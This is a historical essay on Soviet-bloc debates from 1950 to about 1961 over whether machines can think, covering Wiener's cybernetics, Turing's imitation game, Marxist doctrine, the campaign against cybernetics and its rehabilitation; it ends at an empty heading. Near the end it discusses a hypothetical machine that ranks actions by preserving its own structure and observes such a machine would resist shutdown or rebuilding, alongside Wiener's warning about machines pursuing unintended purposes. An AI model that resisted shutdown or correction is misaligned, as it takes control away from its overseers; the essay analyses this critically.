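# Soviet-Bloc Debates over Whether Machines Can Think and Surpass Humans, 1950–1989

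## Cybernetics, computers and Marxist philosophy around 1950

From about 1950 to the end of the 1980s, people in the Soviet bloc argued publicly over whether a machine could think, be alive, have wishes of its own or outdo the people who built it. Mathematicians, engineers, philosophers and novelists took part, in the Soviet Union and in allied states such as Poland, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Among the best known were the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, computer scientist Viktor Glushkov and philosopher Evald Ilyenkov, and the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem. Western scientists asked similar questions in the same years, but the ruling parties of the East had an official philosophy with doctrines about matter, life and mind, and anyone there who wrote about thinking machines had to reconcile their answers with it.

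The debates began with cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field and set it out in a 1948 book. Soviet writers later used the word more broadly to include computing and early artificial intelligence.

### Feedback in machines and animals

In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) formed the field's name from the Greek for "steersman", partly in honour of ships' steering engines, which are among the oldest devices to use feedback. A house thermostat also uses feedback. If it is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17, the three-degree gap turns the heating up. The gap shrinks as the room warms, and once the temperature passes 20 the fuel supply drops. Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, describes this as a circular causal loop, in which an action has an effect that leads to a new action,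 and the size of the new action depends on how far the effect still is from the goal. Engineers call the feedback negative because the correction opposes the error.

Wiener described the feedback loop with simple algebra. Let X be the input, A the factor by which a motor amplifies the signal it receives, and λ the fraction of the output that is subtracted from the input. The motor then receives Y = X − λAY, which gives Y = X/(1 + λA), and its output is AX/(1 + λA). If X is 1, A is 100 and λ is 0.1, the output is 100/11, or about 9.1. If the motor loses half its power and A drops to 50, the output drops only to 50/6, or about 8.3, a loss of about 8 per cent. This is why a device with feedback copes so well with changing loads. But if the correction comes back late, it may push the wrong way, and where λA reaches −1, the denominator is zero and the system swings more and more wildly. A badly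 designed thermostat can make the temperature of a house swing in this way.

Few people would have objected to Wiener's theory if it had covered only thermostats, but he applied it in the same terms to animals and human beings. He observed that a person picking up a pencil wills the result without knowing which muscles to contract. The nervous system continually receives information about how far the pencil is from being in the hand, and each stage of the movement reduces that distance. Patients who lose this feedback, as in some forms of syphilis, cannot make the movement properly. The theory also implied an opposite disorder, in which too much correction makes the hand overshoot and swing. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether such a disorder existed, and he immediately identified it as purpose tremor, which often accompanies injuries to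 the cerebellum. This is good evidence that voluntary movement depends on feedback, but it is not yet evidence about thinking.

Wiener found the same principle in homeostasis, the upkeep of steady conditions inside the body. A change of half a degree centigrade in body temperature is generally a sign of illness, and a lasting change of five degrees is hardly compatible with life, so the higher animals need what he called an assembly of thermostats and governors. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that Wiener, Rosenblueth and Bigelow had already erased the difference between machines, animals and humans in a 1943 paper, which gave a single analysis of purposeful behaviour for all three. On that analysis, to have a purpose is to act so as to close the gap between the current state and a goal. One dispute of the following decades was whether wanting something involves more than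 that.

Wiener made two further claims that linked the theory to the mind. He compared the nerve cell, which either fires or rests, with the switches of a digital computer. He also argued that a machine could learn, drawing on the work of the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs came to salivate at a sight that had regularly accompanied food. Wiener sketched a mechanism that could produce such learning. Every state of the system has a value on a scale from "pain" to "pleasure"; a rise on the scale strengthens whatever processes are under way at that moment, and a fall inhibits them. He claimed only that the brain could work this way, but he saw nothing in the nature of a computer that would prevent it from acquiring conditioned reflexes, for instance through lasting changes in the settings of its vacuum tubes. Wiener was thus attributing to machines the same processes that Soviet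 science used to explain mental life in materialist terms. Soviet texts used Pavlov's phrase "higher nervous activity" where others would write "mind".

### Turing's imitation game

In October 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing published *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* in the philosophical journal *Mind*. Turing (1950) thought that asking what people usually mean by "machine" and "think" could not settle whether machines can think, since that would turn the matter into an opinion poll. He proposed a game instead, in which a man, a woman and an interrogator sit apart and exchange typed messages. The interrogator has to work out which of the other two is the man, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Later in the paper a man takes the woman's part, which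 gives the version most people remember, with a machine competing against a human being.

Turing himself raised the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, but do it so differently from a man that it loses the game. He thought this a strong objection, but replied that nobody need worry about it if a machine can play the game well. Playing well is therefore a sufficient sign of thought, but not a necessary one.

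Turing's treatment of materials mattered more for a debate among materialists. He called it a superstition to attach importance to the fact that computers and nervous systems are both electrical, and pointed to Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for a computer made wholly of wheels and cards. Any digital computer with enough storage and speed can, with the right program, mimic any other machine that moves between distinct states, so he thought the similarities that mattered were those of function. This comes close to the functional definition of thinking, by which anything that behaves in the relevant ways thinks, whatever it is made of. Turing did not quite adopt that definition, because he held the original question, whether machines can think, "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Kolmogorov would criticise his substitute for it in 1961. Turing predicted that in about fifty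 years a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits, some 6,000 times that of the Manchester machine he knew, would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes.

### The doctrines the disputants quoted

Dialectical materialism, the official Marxist-Leninist philosophy, holds that everything is matter and that higher forms of matter obey laws that cannot be reduced to those of lower forms. Although it is associated with Marx, it draws largely on the writings of his collaborator Friedrich Engels and of Lenin. Jordan argues in *Marx Myths and Legends* that Marx's own materialism was some way from the version in the polemic *Anti-Dühring*, the book in which Engels wrote most directly about life.

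Engels, in *Ludwig Feuerbach and the End of Classical German Philosophy*, called the relation of thinking to being the great basic question of all philosophy. Materialists explain thought by starting from things, while idealists start from thought. Lenin (1909), in *Materialism and Empirio-criticism*, placed every philosopher on one of these two opposing lines. He also supplied the account of mind that Soviet writers call reflection theory, in which consciousness is matter's capacity to reflect the world, a capacity that reaches its highest point in the human brain. He held that sensations and ideas are images or reflections of things, and that a consistent materialist must not call them mere "symbols". Since a computer only operates on symbols, philosophers trained on this passage already had grounds to object to the idea that it could think.

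Some who call themselves materialists also reject the claim about higher forms. Engels wrote that eighteenth-century materialists explained everything by mechanics because it was the only science then in any finished state. They thought man was a machine, as Descartes had thought animals were. Marxists use the term mechanistic materialism for the error of treating life and mind as nothing more than complicated mechanism. In their view, it rightly explains mind by matter but misses everything that is new in the higher forms.

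Marxist philosophy explains how new things arise by the law that quantity turns into quality, meaning that enough gradual change produces something new in kind. The stock example is water, which heats gradually and then turns to steam at a particular point. In *Anti-Dühring*, Engels applied the law to the passage from mechanism to thought, which cyberneticians would later try to cross. Eugen Dühring, the German writer he was attacking, had claimed that a single series of intermediate steps leads from the mechanics of pressure and impact to the linking of sensations and ideas. Engels replied that this was only half right unless one added the points at which gradual change becomes a leap. People later used both halves of this reply. A defender of machines could say that enough intermediate steps do lead from mechanism to thought, and a critic could say that adding more mechanism of the same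 kind never gets there.

Engels's definition of life gave less support to the idea that machines could think. He called life "the mode of existence of albuminous bodies", or proteins in modern terms, and said that it consists essentially in the constant renewal of their chemical constituents. Biologists defined life by metabolism, the exchange of matter with the surroundings, but Engels objected that this also occurs in lifeless processes. In the making of sulphuric acid, nitric acid gives up oxygen to sulphur dioxide, takes up more from the air and begins again, so that in theory a tiny amount could go on working for ever. Engels held that a living body, unlike a lifeless one, lasts only by changing. Weathering destroys a rock and oxidation turns metal to rust, whereas a protein body decomposes and dies when its exchange of matter stops. He also tied sensation to certain proteins not yet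 identified, and denied that it needs nerves.

A machine of metal and glass fails Engels's definition of life, but two passages in the same chapter help the other side. Engels wrote that if chemists ever produced protein artificially, it would have to show the phenomena of life, however weak, so he saw nothing in principle against making life in a laboratory. He also called his definition "very inadequate" and thought all definitions had little scientific value. If the definition only generalises from the organisms he knew, it leaves open what people might later build from other materials, though many later disputants thought it ruled out life in anything but protein.

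### Two charges against the thinking machine, and the materialist's reply

In 1953 an author writing as "Materialist" condemned cybernetics in the Soviet philosophers' journal as "mechanicism turning into idealism" (quoted in Peters 2012, *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*). There is reasoning behind the phrase, although it looks like a contradiction because the two errors lie on opposite sides of materialism.

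The charge of mechanism is that calling a computer a thinking thing extends the principles of computing machines to nature and society "without due regard for their qualitative peculiarities", in Materialist's words, and so repeats the eighteenth century's mistake with vacuum tubes in place of clockwork. The charge of idealism follows because a brain and a computer differ in substance, history and way of living, but could share a pattern of signals. If that pattern is thought, then thought no longer depends on the particular matter that carries it, and a Marxist critic would see this as the soul under another name. Other Soviet critics of 1951 applied Lenin's complaint about symbols to the logicians, attacking the belief that thinking is nothing but operations with signs as "semantic idealism".

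Wiener had given his critics a line to quote when he wrote that "information is information, not matter or energy." The line would alarm a reader taught that everything is matter, but it is less alarming in context. Wiener was mocking an older materialism in which the brain secretes thought as the liver secretes bile, and he added that no materialism could survive without admitting his point. He thought he was repairing materialism. Lenin's definition of matter might also have protected him, since it requires only that matter be objective reality outside our consciousness, as quoted in Wikipedia's *Materialism and Empirio-criticism*. A signal from a thermostat to a boiler meets that condition, because it exists whether or not anyone is thinking about it. The charge of idealism therefore looks weak against Wiener's thermostats. It has more force against the view that any system with the right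 pattern of signals has a mind, because that view treats the pattern alone as enough to produce one.

A materialist could also feel bound to accept a thinking machine. Engels had rejected the idea of a soul that inhabits the body and leaves it at death, and held that thinking is something bodies do. His evidence included the synthesis of urea, an organic substance, from inorganic ones, the discovery that all living things are made of cells, and Darwin's theory of evolution, which left no difference in kind between man and other life. Each closed a gap that people had once thought only God could bridge. If matter came to think through a long natural history, then anyone who denies that engineers could ever arrange matter so that it thinks is suggesting that the brain contains something besides matter and its arrangement, which is the idealist's position. This is a strong argument that a thinking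 machine is possible in principle, but it does not show that a digital computer is the right arrangement of matter. Most of the serious disagreement in later decades was over that second question, and in particular whether thinking needs protein, a body with needs, or a society and its language.

### How a Soviet public debate worked

Soviet citizens read these arguments in print and could judge a text's authority partly by where it appeared. *Voprosy filosofii* (Questions of Philosophy), which published Materialist's article, was a leading journal for ideological disputes. The *Concise Dictionary of Philosophy* gave the approved view of each subject, and its 1954 edition still listed cybernetics as a "reactionary pseudoscience". Literary newspapers had more authority than a Western reader might expect, and the leading one, *Literaturnaya gazeta* (Literary Gazette), ran some of the press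 attacks on Wiener. Popular science magazines such as *Tekhnika – molodezhi* (Technology for Youth) later brought the arguments to a mass readership.

Certain books were treated as beyond dispute, including Lenin's *Materialism and Empirio-criticism*, which the preface in his collected works describes as the theoretical preparation for the Bolshevik Party. Showing that an opponent contradicted it was therefore a political attack as well as a philosophical one, and it was prudent to present a new idea as what Engels or Lenin had meant all along. Readers of these texts need to allow for this, but the philosophy was not always a disguise. Peters notes that many Soviet scientists drew real inspiration from dialectical materialism in their work, and the arguments about leaps and levels are often too carefully made to be lip service.

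Censorship prevented most people who read that Wiener was wrong from reading Wiener himself. According to Peters, Soviet research libraries withdrew Wiener's book from regular circulation after 1950, and apparently only secret military libraries kept copies in the following years. Even so, Peters finds little sign that the campaigns of those years were masterfully orchestrated. He describes them as messy and full of ritual, posturing and routine debate.

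After Stalin died in March 1953, the limits on debate began to loosen. The first public defences of cybernetics came in 1955. In 1956 Nikita Khrushchev, the new party leader, denounced Stalin's crimes to a party congress and called for correcting erroneous views in history, philosophy, economics and other sciences. By 1959 the party had withdrawn Stalin's short history of the party, long a kind of catechism, saying it was full of errors. But Khrushchev wanted the corrections made "from the Marxist-Leninist viewpoint", so writers who wanted to defend the idea of thinking machines still had to base their arguments on Engels and Lenin.

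## From condemnation to acceptance, 1950–1960

On 23 January 1950 the American magazine *Time* ran a cover story about the Mark III computer under the cover line "Can Man Build a Superman?" Harvard University had built the machine for the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, according to *Time*'s *The Thinking Machine*. On 4 May Boris Agapov, the science editor of *Literaturnaya gazeta*, answered with a satire on American enthusiasm for thinking machines. The Soviet press campaign against cybernetics began with his article, which *Time*'s publisher called "splenetic, windy" in *A Letter From The Publisher* (1950). The historian Slava Gerovitch, writing in *Nautilus*, infers from the article that Agapov had not read Norbert Wiener and had relied only on that issue of *Time*, possibly on little more than its cover.

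### What the critics argued

Agapov wrote mostly about motives. He claimed that capitalists had a "sweet dream" of replacing class-conscious workers, and soldiers who might refuse to fight for the bourgeoisie, with obedient robots. He also mocked American businessmen for wanting machines to process economic information. None of this bears on whether a machine can think. But a robot would need to be fairly intelligent to do a soldier's job, so Agapov implicitly credited machines with more ability than the philosophers later did.

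The psychologist Mikhail Yaroshevsky supplied the philosophical vocabulary. He published one attack in a 1951 collection and another in *Literaturnaya gazeta* on 5 April 1952. Burda's *How Cybernetics Ceased to Be a Pseudoscience* gives the title of the second as "Cybernetics: The Science of Obscurantists". That article also appeared in East German translation. Yaroshevsky accused Wiener of reducing human thought to formal operations with signs. He also returned to Agapov's theme with a new example, an astronomer who draws a salary, strikes for higher pay and votes communist, and whom the bourgeoisie would like to replace with an unpaid robot.

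Wiener had written that the computer revolution was "bound to devalue the human brain", as the industrial revolution had devalued the arm. He meant this as a criticism of a society that values people by what they can sell. Yaroshevsky concluded from it that "semanticists-cannibals" wanted to exterminate most of humanity. According to Gerovitch (2001), Yaroshevsky had not read Wiener either and drew largely on Agapov. Gerovitch's title, *Russian Scandals*, comes from a parlour game in which players whisper a message round a circle and then see how it has changed.

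"Whom Does Cybernetics Serve?", a 1953 article by "Materialist", is abusive but more serious. Pospelov and Fet (1998) reprint it in full in *Essays on the History of Computer Science in Russia*. Materialist accepted computers as calculators, praising them for doing in minutes the integral and differential calculations that took a trained mathematician a week, and noted that Soviet builders already used them. He objected to Wiener and his followers treating the working of these machines as a key to life, mind and society.

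Materialist's chief example was a remark by John Young, a London professor, that the brain is a giant computer with 15 billion cells in place of the 23,000 tubes of the largest machine yet built. This implied that brains and computers differ only in quantity, but Materialist insisted that they differ in quality. Materialist's best argument was that people had designed every part of the self-regulating machines cyberneticians admired, and that these machines could act only on settings people had chosen. This was true of nearly every machine operating in 1953, but less clearly true of the kind Wiener had sketched, whose responses change with experience. The designer fixes the rule by which such a machine learns, but what it learns depends on what it encounters afterwards.

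Materialist also appealed to Pavlov. The British researcher Grey Walter had built a device that could start moving at a whistle, moved towards weak light and away from strong light, and found its way round obstacles. Wiener saw no reason why machines could not have conditioned reflexes. Materialist replied that such a device had nothing in common with human reflexes, because humans have speech, which Pavlov called the second signal system and which makes abstraction possible. This was a real difference, since no machine of the time used language. But the same article describes the brain's activity as "strictly determined" by outside influences, and an engineer might hope to copy a strictly determined response.

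Materialist also claimed that cyberneticians left consciousness out of their theory because nobody could attribute it to a machine, and quoted the French physicist Louis de Broglie to the same effect. This is a fair objection to a theory of behaviour that claims to be a complete theory of mind, but it is circular as a proof that no machine could be conscious, because it assumes that consciousness cannot be attributed to a machine.

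Much of the rest of the article depends on the question in its title. Materialist thought that the eighteenth-century Frenchman La Mettrie had served progress by comparing man to a machine, because the comparison left no room for divine forces in the body. In the 1950s, Materialist held, the same comparison served people who wanted to degrade workers. But who might welcome an idea has no bearing on whether it is true. Materialist did ask one good economic question, which was who would buy what the machines made if they displaced every worker of average ability, as Wiener feared.

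Edmund Berkeley, an American writer on computers, doubted that robots by themselves endangered people but feared what would happen if people hostile to society gained control of them. Materialist took him to mean communists. Both saw the danger in the people who controlled the machines, though they disagreed about whom to fear.

The article set the tone for the 1954 *Concise Dictionary of Philosophy*, which had a print run of 1.5 million copies. The dictionary's entry on cybernetics described an imperialist utopia in which machines in factories and in war replace living people who think and fight for their own interests.

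### Computers under other names

While the newspapers mocked machines that gave military orders, the Soviet military was acquiring computers as fast as it could. In 1951 the engineer Sergei Lebedev's group in Kiev started up the MESM, which the computer scientist Dmitri Pospelov, in his introduction to the collection he edited with Fet, calls the first computer in continental Europe. In January 1950, the month of the *Time* cover, the government had set two secret programmes competing to build a large high-speed machine. It chose the Strela over the BESM in 1954, and seven copies of the Strela were used for work on the hydrogen bomb, simulations of nuclear strikes, missile defence and other military projects.

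The people who built and programmed these machines had to be careful how they described them. Gerovitch reports in Nautilus that they wrote "storage" instead of "memory", "data" instead of "information", and "the statistical theory of electrical signal transmission with noise" instead of "information theory". Even "logical operations" was risky, because a suspicious reader could take it to imply that machines think. These substitutions show that part of the philosophical quarrel was about vocabulary. Calling a set of relays a memory compares it to a person, and it was reasonable to ask how far that comparison held.

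Secrecy also determined who could answer the critics, because Wiener's book was out of general circulation and people with security clearance were the most likely to have read it. Anatoly Kitov, an artillery officer with mathematical training, read it in 1951 in the library of SKB-245, the design bureau that was building the Strela. He soon became head of the Ministry of Defence's computing centre. Pospelov notes that military authors wrote all the first unclassified Soviet books on cybernetics, computers and programming. He believes that without pressure from the military, conservative philosophers would have held the field back for decades, as had happened with genetics.

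### The defence of 1955

Kitov wrote a paper defending cybernetics and worked on it with the mathematician Alexei Lyapunov. They added a third author, Sergei Sobolev, the chief mathematician of the nuclear weapons programme, whose name gave the paper weight. They submitted it to *Voprosy filosofii*, the journal that had published Materialist. According to Pospelov, the editors asked only for permission from the party's Central Committee. Officials there thought the initiative timely but wanted evidence that scientists supported it, so Kitov and Lyapunov spent about a year and a half lecturing at institutes and universities. At Moscow University in 1954, the discussion grew so heated that the organisers called two long breaks so that opponents could settle some of their objections in private.

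The editors gave way easily, which complicates the usual picture of philosophers persecuting scientists. Krushanov (2021) proposes revising that picture in *On the History of Cybernetics in the USSR*. The philosophers' journal published both the fiercest attack and the defence, and in both cases its editors seem to have followed closely what the party wanted.

Lyapunov had already made the argument in a lecture on 24 June 1954. He discussed a machine that controls the lifts in a tall building and another, still hypothetical, that proves theorems in plane geometry. He said that the person who wrote the program does the creative work, although the machine's behaviour may look intelligent and even creative. This is nearly Materialist's argument about the smallest screw. Materialist used it to condemn talk of thinking machines, whereas Lyapunov used it to reassure his listeners that a materialist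 need not be afraid to give a machine logical problems.

The paper appeared in August 1955, and Flores (2022), in *Soviet Cybernetics*, gives it in English as "Key Features of Cybernetics". Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov begin with a measure of information. If a message picks out one of *n* equally likely possibilities, it carries I = log₂ *n* units. The Czech philosopher Arnošt Kolman, then living in the Soviet Union, gave an easy illustration in the same issue. Suppose that a picture is somewhere in a book of 1,024 pages. A reader who looks through one half, then half of whichever half contains it, and so on, finds it in ten steps, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. When the possibilities are not equally likely, the measure becomes

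H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ),

where each p is the probability of one outcome. The toss of a fair coin yields one unit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten yields about 0.47, because the result is seldom a surprise, and a coin that always lands heads yields nothing.

Critics had used Wiener's statement that information is neither matter nor energy to make information sound like a spirit. Sobolev and his co-authors used the formula to define information as a number that anyone can calculate from probabilities. They compared the introduction of this quantity to that of energy, which had given physicists a single point of view on all natural phenomena and let them discard false theories. Because the same formula applies to a telephone line and a nerve, machines and organisms can be compared exactly in at least one respect.

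The paper then explains that a computer, unlike an adding machine, can choose its next step according to the results so far. It also stores its program as numbers alongside the data, so it can alter the program as it runs. The paper argues that these two features allow a machine to judge its intermediate results and work out the rest of its program from a few general principles, and calls this a self-organising process. Like Wiener, the paper compares the nerve cell to a switch, adding that whether the cell fires depends on the signals arriving from its neighbours. To make a machine learn, a programmer can arrange for it to respond to a signal more reliably the more often the signal comes. If the signal stays away for long, the machine may forget the response. The paper considers this similar to the formation of a conditioned reflex, and it describes the machine's system of commands as a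 primitive semblance of language.

By this point they have attributed logic, memory, learning and the beginnings of speech to machines, but they do not attribute thought. Machines, they write, "do not and certainly never will replace the human brain", just as a shovel does not replace the hand. They argue that the fine wiring of the brain is partly random, while a computer's is not, and that the brain survives the loss of cells, while one bad contact among hundreds of thousands can stop a machine. Both points were true of the hardware of 1955, but the first was out of date within five years, when even an opponent of thinking machines could cite designs with an element of chance. Their last reason is the brain's capacity for endless self-development and creativity, which a machine will never attain "in full". They offer no argument for this, and elsewhere they predict that computers will carry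 out ever more complex processes of human thought, so on their account the gap would keep shrinking but never close.

They also stretch Wiener's meaning a little to fit their argument. They quote his line about information and explain it as meaning that a machine's "thinking" comes from the program a human enters, though the line does not mention programmers.

Gerovitch sums up the paper's argument as saying that cybernetics works and must therefore be ideologically correct. This fits its pages on translation, traffic control and automatic factories, but the paper also makes the philosophical claim that modeling the nervous system with electronic circuits is "profoundly materialistic". It even adopts the campaign's suspicious manner, suggesting that Western reactionaries might have spread the idealist reading of cybernetics on purpose, to disorient Soviet scientists and slow them down.

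### Kolman on analogy and identity

Kolman's paper "What Is Cybernetics?" treats the philosophical questions more fully. It reached Czechoslovak readers the next year as Kolman (1956), in *Co je to kybernetika*. Pospelov remembers both defences as free of direct polemic, but Kolman named Materialist's article in his first sentence. He agreed with its criticism of the publicity surrounding cybernetics and the claims to replace psychology and the social sciences, but thought it foolish to dismiss the whole field as a mystification. He argued that hostile governments would hardly found institutes and call congresses only to discredit Pavlov, since they had cheaper propaganda for that. He also pointed out that de Broglie, whom Materialist had quoted against cybernetics, had chaired a conference on it in 1951 and had written about its merits in the same article as his criticisms.

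Kolman held that cybernetics studied processes that differ in nature but share a quantitative form. Physics already had such a science in the theory of oscillations, which describes sound, light, electric currents and earthquakes with the same equations. He recalled that James Clerk Maxwell had worked out much of electrodynamics by comparing the electromagnetic field to an incompressible fluid, without believing that electricity was a fluid. He considered such analogies harmless, and often fruitful, as long as one remembered their limits.

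Kolman applied this to a toy called "the mouse in the maze", which an English firm hired out to schools. An iron mouse wandered through a box of 25 cells until it reached a piece of iron "bacon", which took about 120 seconds. On the second run it followed the shortest route and needed 15 seconds. The firm's prospectus presented this as a demonstration of how conditioned reflexes arise. Kolman thought it ridiculous to say that the machine had a conditioned reflex or a memory, but not to say that lasting electromagnetic connections had formed in it and that the mouse therefore made no more useless movements.

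A few pages later, Kolman defends the term "memory" for machines, which he has just rejected. Psychologists can give people fifty random syllables to learn, count how many they still know every few days, and plot the averages as a curve of forgetting that theory can also predict. Because such quantitative laws exist, Kolman writes, engineers did not call part of the computer its "memory" by chance, and no better term is available. The two passages are compatible if "memory" in a machine means only what the quantitative law covers. Kolman briefly explains what more there is to human memory by saying that people form logical connections even among senseless syllables, so their remembering changes with time, whereas a machine's store must keep constant characteristics.

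Kolman also made a counter-accusation, warning that critics who deny any analogy between living and lifeless processes are often hiding neovitalism, the belief that life involves something beyond matter. After 1955 a Marxist could therefore err either by equating the brain with a machine or by separating the two completely.

Kolman's mathematical argument for the limits of machines is less successful. Soviet logicians, among them Andrei Markov and Pyotr Novikov, had proved that no single algorithm can solve every problem in certain classes, so each problem needs its own treatment. Kolman inferred that machines could never wholly replace the mathematician. These results limit any fixed procedure, but they do not show that mathematicians are free of such limits. Turing had made the same reply to a similar objection in 1950.

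Kolman ended with Marx's description of machines as organs of the human brain made by the human hand. Technology had until then extended the hand, he wrote, and was now beginning to extend the brain. This gave machines a respectable place in Marxist history as tools, which do not compete with their owners.

### Kolmogorov's encyclopaedia article and Berg's council

Acceptance followed quickly. An extra printing of the *Concise Dictionary of Philosophy* in 1955 dropped the entry on cybernetics. In 1958 Igor Poletaev, another military author, published *Signal*, the first original Soviet monograph on cybernetics. In the same year Lyapunov launched the series *Problems of Cybernetics*, and the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* carried an article on cybernetics by Kolmogorov.

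Kolmogorov defined cybernetics as the study of how machines, organisms and combinations of them receive, store, process and use information. Scholars had argued over whether it was a legitimate field, and he reduced this to the question of whether what these processes had in common was substantial enough for a single theory. He answered firmly that it was, though he thought that only the first steps had been taken. Information theory was the most developed part.

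Kolmogorov also wrote that, for cybernetics, the material of the devices or organs that process information is secondary, as is the amount of energy they use. In his view, people had built automatic devices to take over some of their own functions, so the devices naturally imitated the nervous system's reflexes in simple cases and its thinking in more complex ones. If the material is secondary, a Marxist critic can no longer distinguish humans from machines by arguing that humans are made of protein. Kolmogorov still distinguished them on the ground that machines only serve human purposes, but he had changed his position by 1961.

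In 1959 the Academy of Sciences set up a Scientific Council on Cybernetics. This was the work of Aksel Berg, an admiral who had been deputy minister of defence for radio-electronics from 1953 to 1957 and knew how to get things done in Soviet institutions. Scholars could now pursue subjects that had been in trouble under Stalin by calling them cybernetics. Genetics became "biological cybernetics" and mathematical economics became "economic cybernetics". The party programme of 1961 listed cybernetics among the things crucial to building communism, and newspapers that had mocked robots now wrote about "machines of communism".

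### How Soviet writers received Wiener's warnings

Wiener's reputation recovered along with the field's. Critics in 1950–53 had presented him as wanting to replace workers with machines. Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov replied that the Soviet press had unjustly attributed to him the view that automatic machines are fundamentally hostile to man. He had instead written that machines could do harm in a capitalist society, where everything has its price, and that the remedy was a society that valued human life for itself. The three regretted that he did not recognise the need for a social revolution. Kolman praised the attack on American monopolies in Wiener's second book, *The Human Use of Human Beings*. But he criticised Wiener's remark that whether a machine thinks is only a matter of definition, because he saw in it the pragmatist doctrine that whatever is useful is true.

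This was a fair reading of the 1948 book, where the warnings are largely about employment and the market. It was also convenient, because if the danger depended on who owned the machines, a socialist country faced none. The 1955 paper said that automation under socialism makes labour easier and more productive. Censors reinforced this reading by removing from the 1958 Russian translation of *Cybernetics* any passage that a reader could take as criticism of the Soviet system or its economy. A fuller edition appeared only after the second American edition of 1961.

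In the summer of 1960 Wiener visited Moscow during the first world congress on automatic control, which brought together engineers from East and West. That May he had warned in *Science* that machines that learn may act faster than people can check them and in ways their designers did not foresee, so we had better be sure that the purpose we put into the machine is the one we really want. Public ownership does not protect against this danger, because a planning ministry can state its purposes as badly as a private firm. The Soviet defenders of 1955 had answered Wiener's fears about capitalism, but their answer does not address it.

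### Does consciousness need life?

By 1960 philosophers could argue about thinking machines in print without accusing each other of serving imperialism. In 1959 M. N. Andryushchenko argued in the journal *Filosofskie nauki* (Philosophical Sciences) that a machine cannot think because consciousness is a product of highly organised organic matter. Borshchev, Rokhlin and Il'in replied in 1960, in a paper published in English as *Some Philosophical Problems of Cybernetics* (1961), that a machine with a quality analogous to consciousness is possible and that a dialectical materialist may say so.

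To the old charge of idealism, they replied that a thinking machine would be a material object, and asked, "Where is the idealism here?" They answered the old charge of mechanism by using Engels's account of life against his Soviet followers. Life, they argued, arose from inorganic nature as its organisation grew more complex, and when chemists try to create life in the laboratory, nobody accuses them of reducing life to chemistry, because everyone expects a new quality to emerge. They asked why a sufficiently complex automatic machine should not acquire a new quality too.

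An opponent could object that the two cases differ because life came from lifeless matter, while consciousness, as far as anyone knows, has come only from life. Borshchev and his co-authors answered that this treats the history of one planet as a law, and recalled Engels's unflattering remarks about such geocentrism. They divided the systems that could be conscious into those based on life, as on earth, and those that might be based on physical or other forms of motion. They thought people in the century of the first space flights should be ready to meet minds without life, and that such minds might also arise on earth as automatic machines grew more complex.

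The argument is good but limited. It shows that nothing in Engels rules out the possibility and that only a single case supports tying mind to protein. However, it gives no reason to think that complexity in electronic circuits is the kind that produces consciousness.

Andryushchenko had also written that "a machine has no aim, no needs, and no criteria." The three critics admitted that this was true of the machines of the day, but described a possible machine for which it would be false. This machine would have a general algorithm from its builders, artificial sense organs to take in information, and the accumulated knowledge of mankind in a formal language it could process. The algorithm would use all this to construct various programs of action, compare them by some general criterion, such as the preservation of the machine's own structure, and choose the best. The critics proposed that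 choosing a program is setting a goal, and that running it is pursuing the goal.

They seem to have chosen this example, a machine that ranks all its possible actions by whether they keep it intact, because its goal resembles what living things want. The example is startling next to Wiener's warning of the same year. Such a machine has a reason to resist anybody who wants to switch it off or rebuild it. Neither they nor their opponent raised this point, because both sides were concerned with whether the machine's goal would be a real goal.

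Replying in the same issue, Andryushchenko noted that the critics spoke sometimes of a machine that thinks and sometimes of one with a property *analogous* to thinking. Andryushchenko accepted the analogy as indisputable but rejected the claim that machines think, calling it a vulgar materialism that reduces the highest form of motion to physics. Kolman had drawn the same distinction, but Andryushchenko developed it by asking what a reflex is for. In an animal, a reflex serves survival, and a previously indifferent signal becomes a matter of life and death. A cybernetic toy that learns to go round an obstacle has nothing at stake, and its builder could just as well have made it keep hitting the obstacle.

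Andryushchenko used Engels's definition of life to explain why organisms have something at stake. A popular book on cybernetics had imagined solar-powered mechanical creatures that seemed to have needs, seeking the sun when their batteries ran low and the shade when they were full. But such a creature, shut away from the light, would keep its structure indefinitely and start up again when recharged, whereas a living thing cut off from its surroundings falls apart. For a computer, isolation is the best way to stay in good order. On this view, thinking grew out of an organism's need to deal with its environment, and later out of the needs of society, so a thing that needs nothing has no basis for thinking.

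Of this decade's arguments against thinking machines, this one is the clearest about what a machine lacks, but it has two weak points. First, a machine can depend on constant renewal, at least for its contents. Some computers of the 1950s stored numbers as pulses travelling round a delay line, a kind of memory that the 1955 paper lists, and the numbers lasted only while the machine kept renewing the pulses. If the power failed, the metal survived but the numbers were lost. Engineers could extend that dependence if they thought it mattered. Second, needs may explain why animals came to think, but it does not follow that a system without needs could not think.

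Andryushchenko also denied that similar results show similar processes. Bees build hexagonal cells, which solve a problem of economy that mathematicians solved only in the nineteenth century, but no one concludes that bees reason. Marx had remarked that even the worst architect differs from the best bee because he builds the cell in his head first. The bee example is a strong objection to crediting a machine with thought because it finds the best solution to one problem. It is weaker against a test like Turing's, in which the interrogator may ask about anything, since a bee's skill does not carry over to a second problem. The hypothetical machine of Borshchev and his co-authors would also compare its programs before acting, which is at least something like building the cell in the head.

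The critics had appealed to the law of quantity and quality. Andryushchenko answered that not every increase in quantity produces a qualitative leap, and that more tubes and more elaborate circuits are still physics. If people ever made a thinking being, Andryushchenko argued, they would do it through organic synthesis, where great victories could be expected. About making one from inorganic material, Andryushchenko claimed only that "contemporary science has no facts which speak in favor of such a view."

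## Kolmogorov's lecture "Automata and Life", 1961

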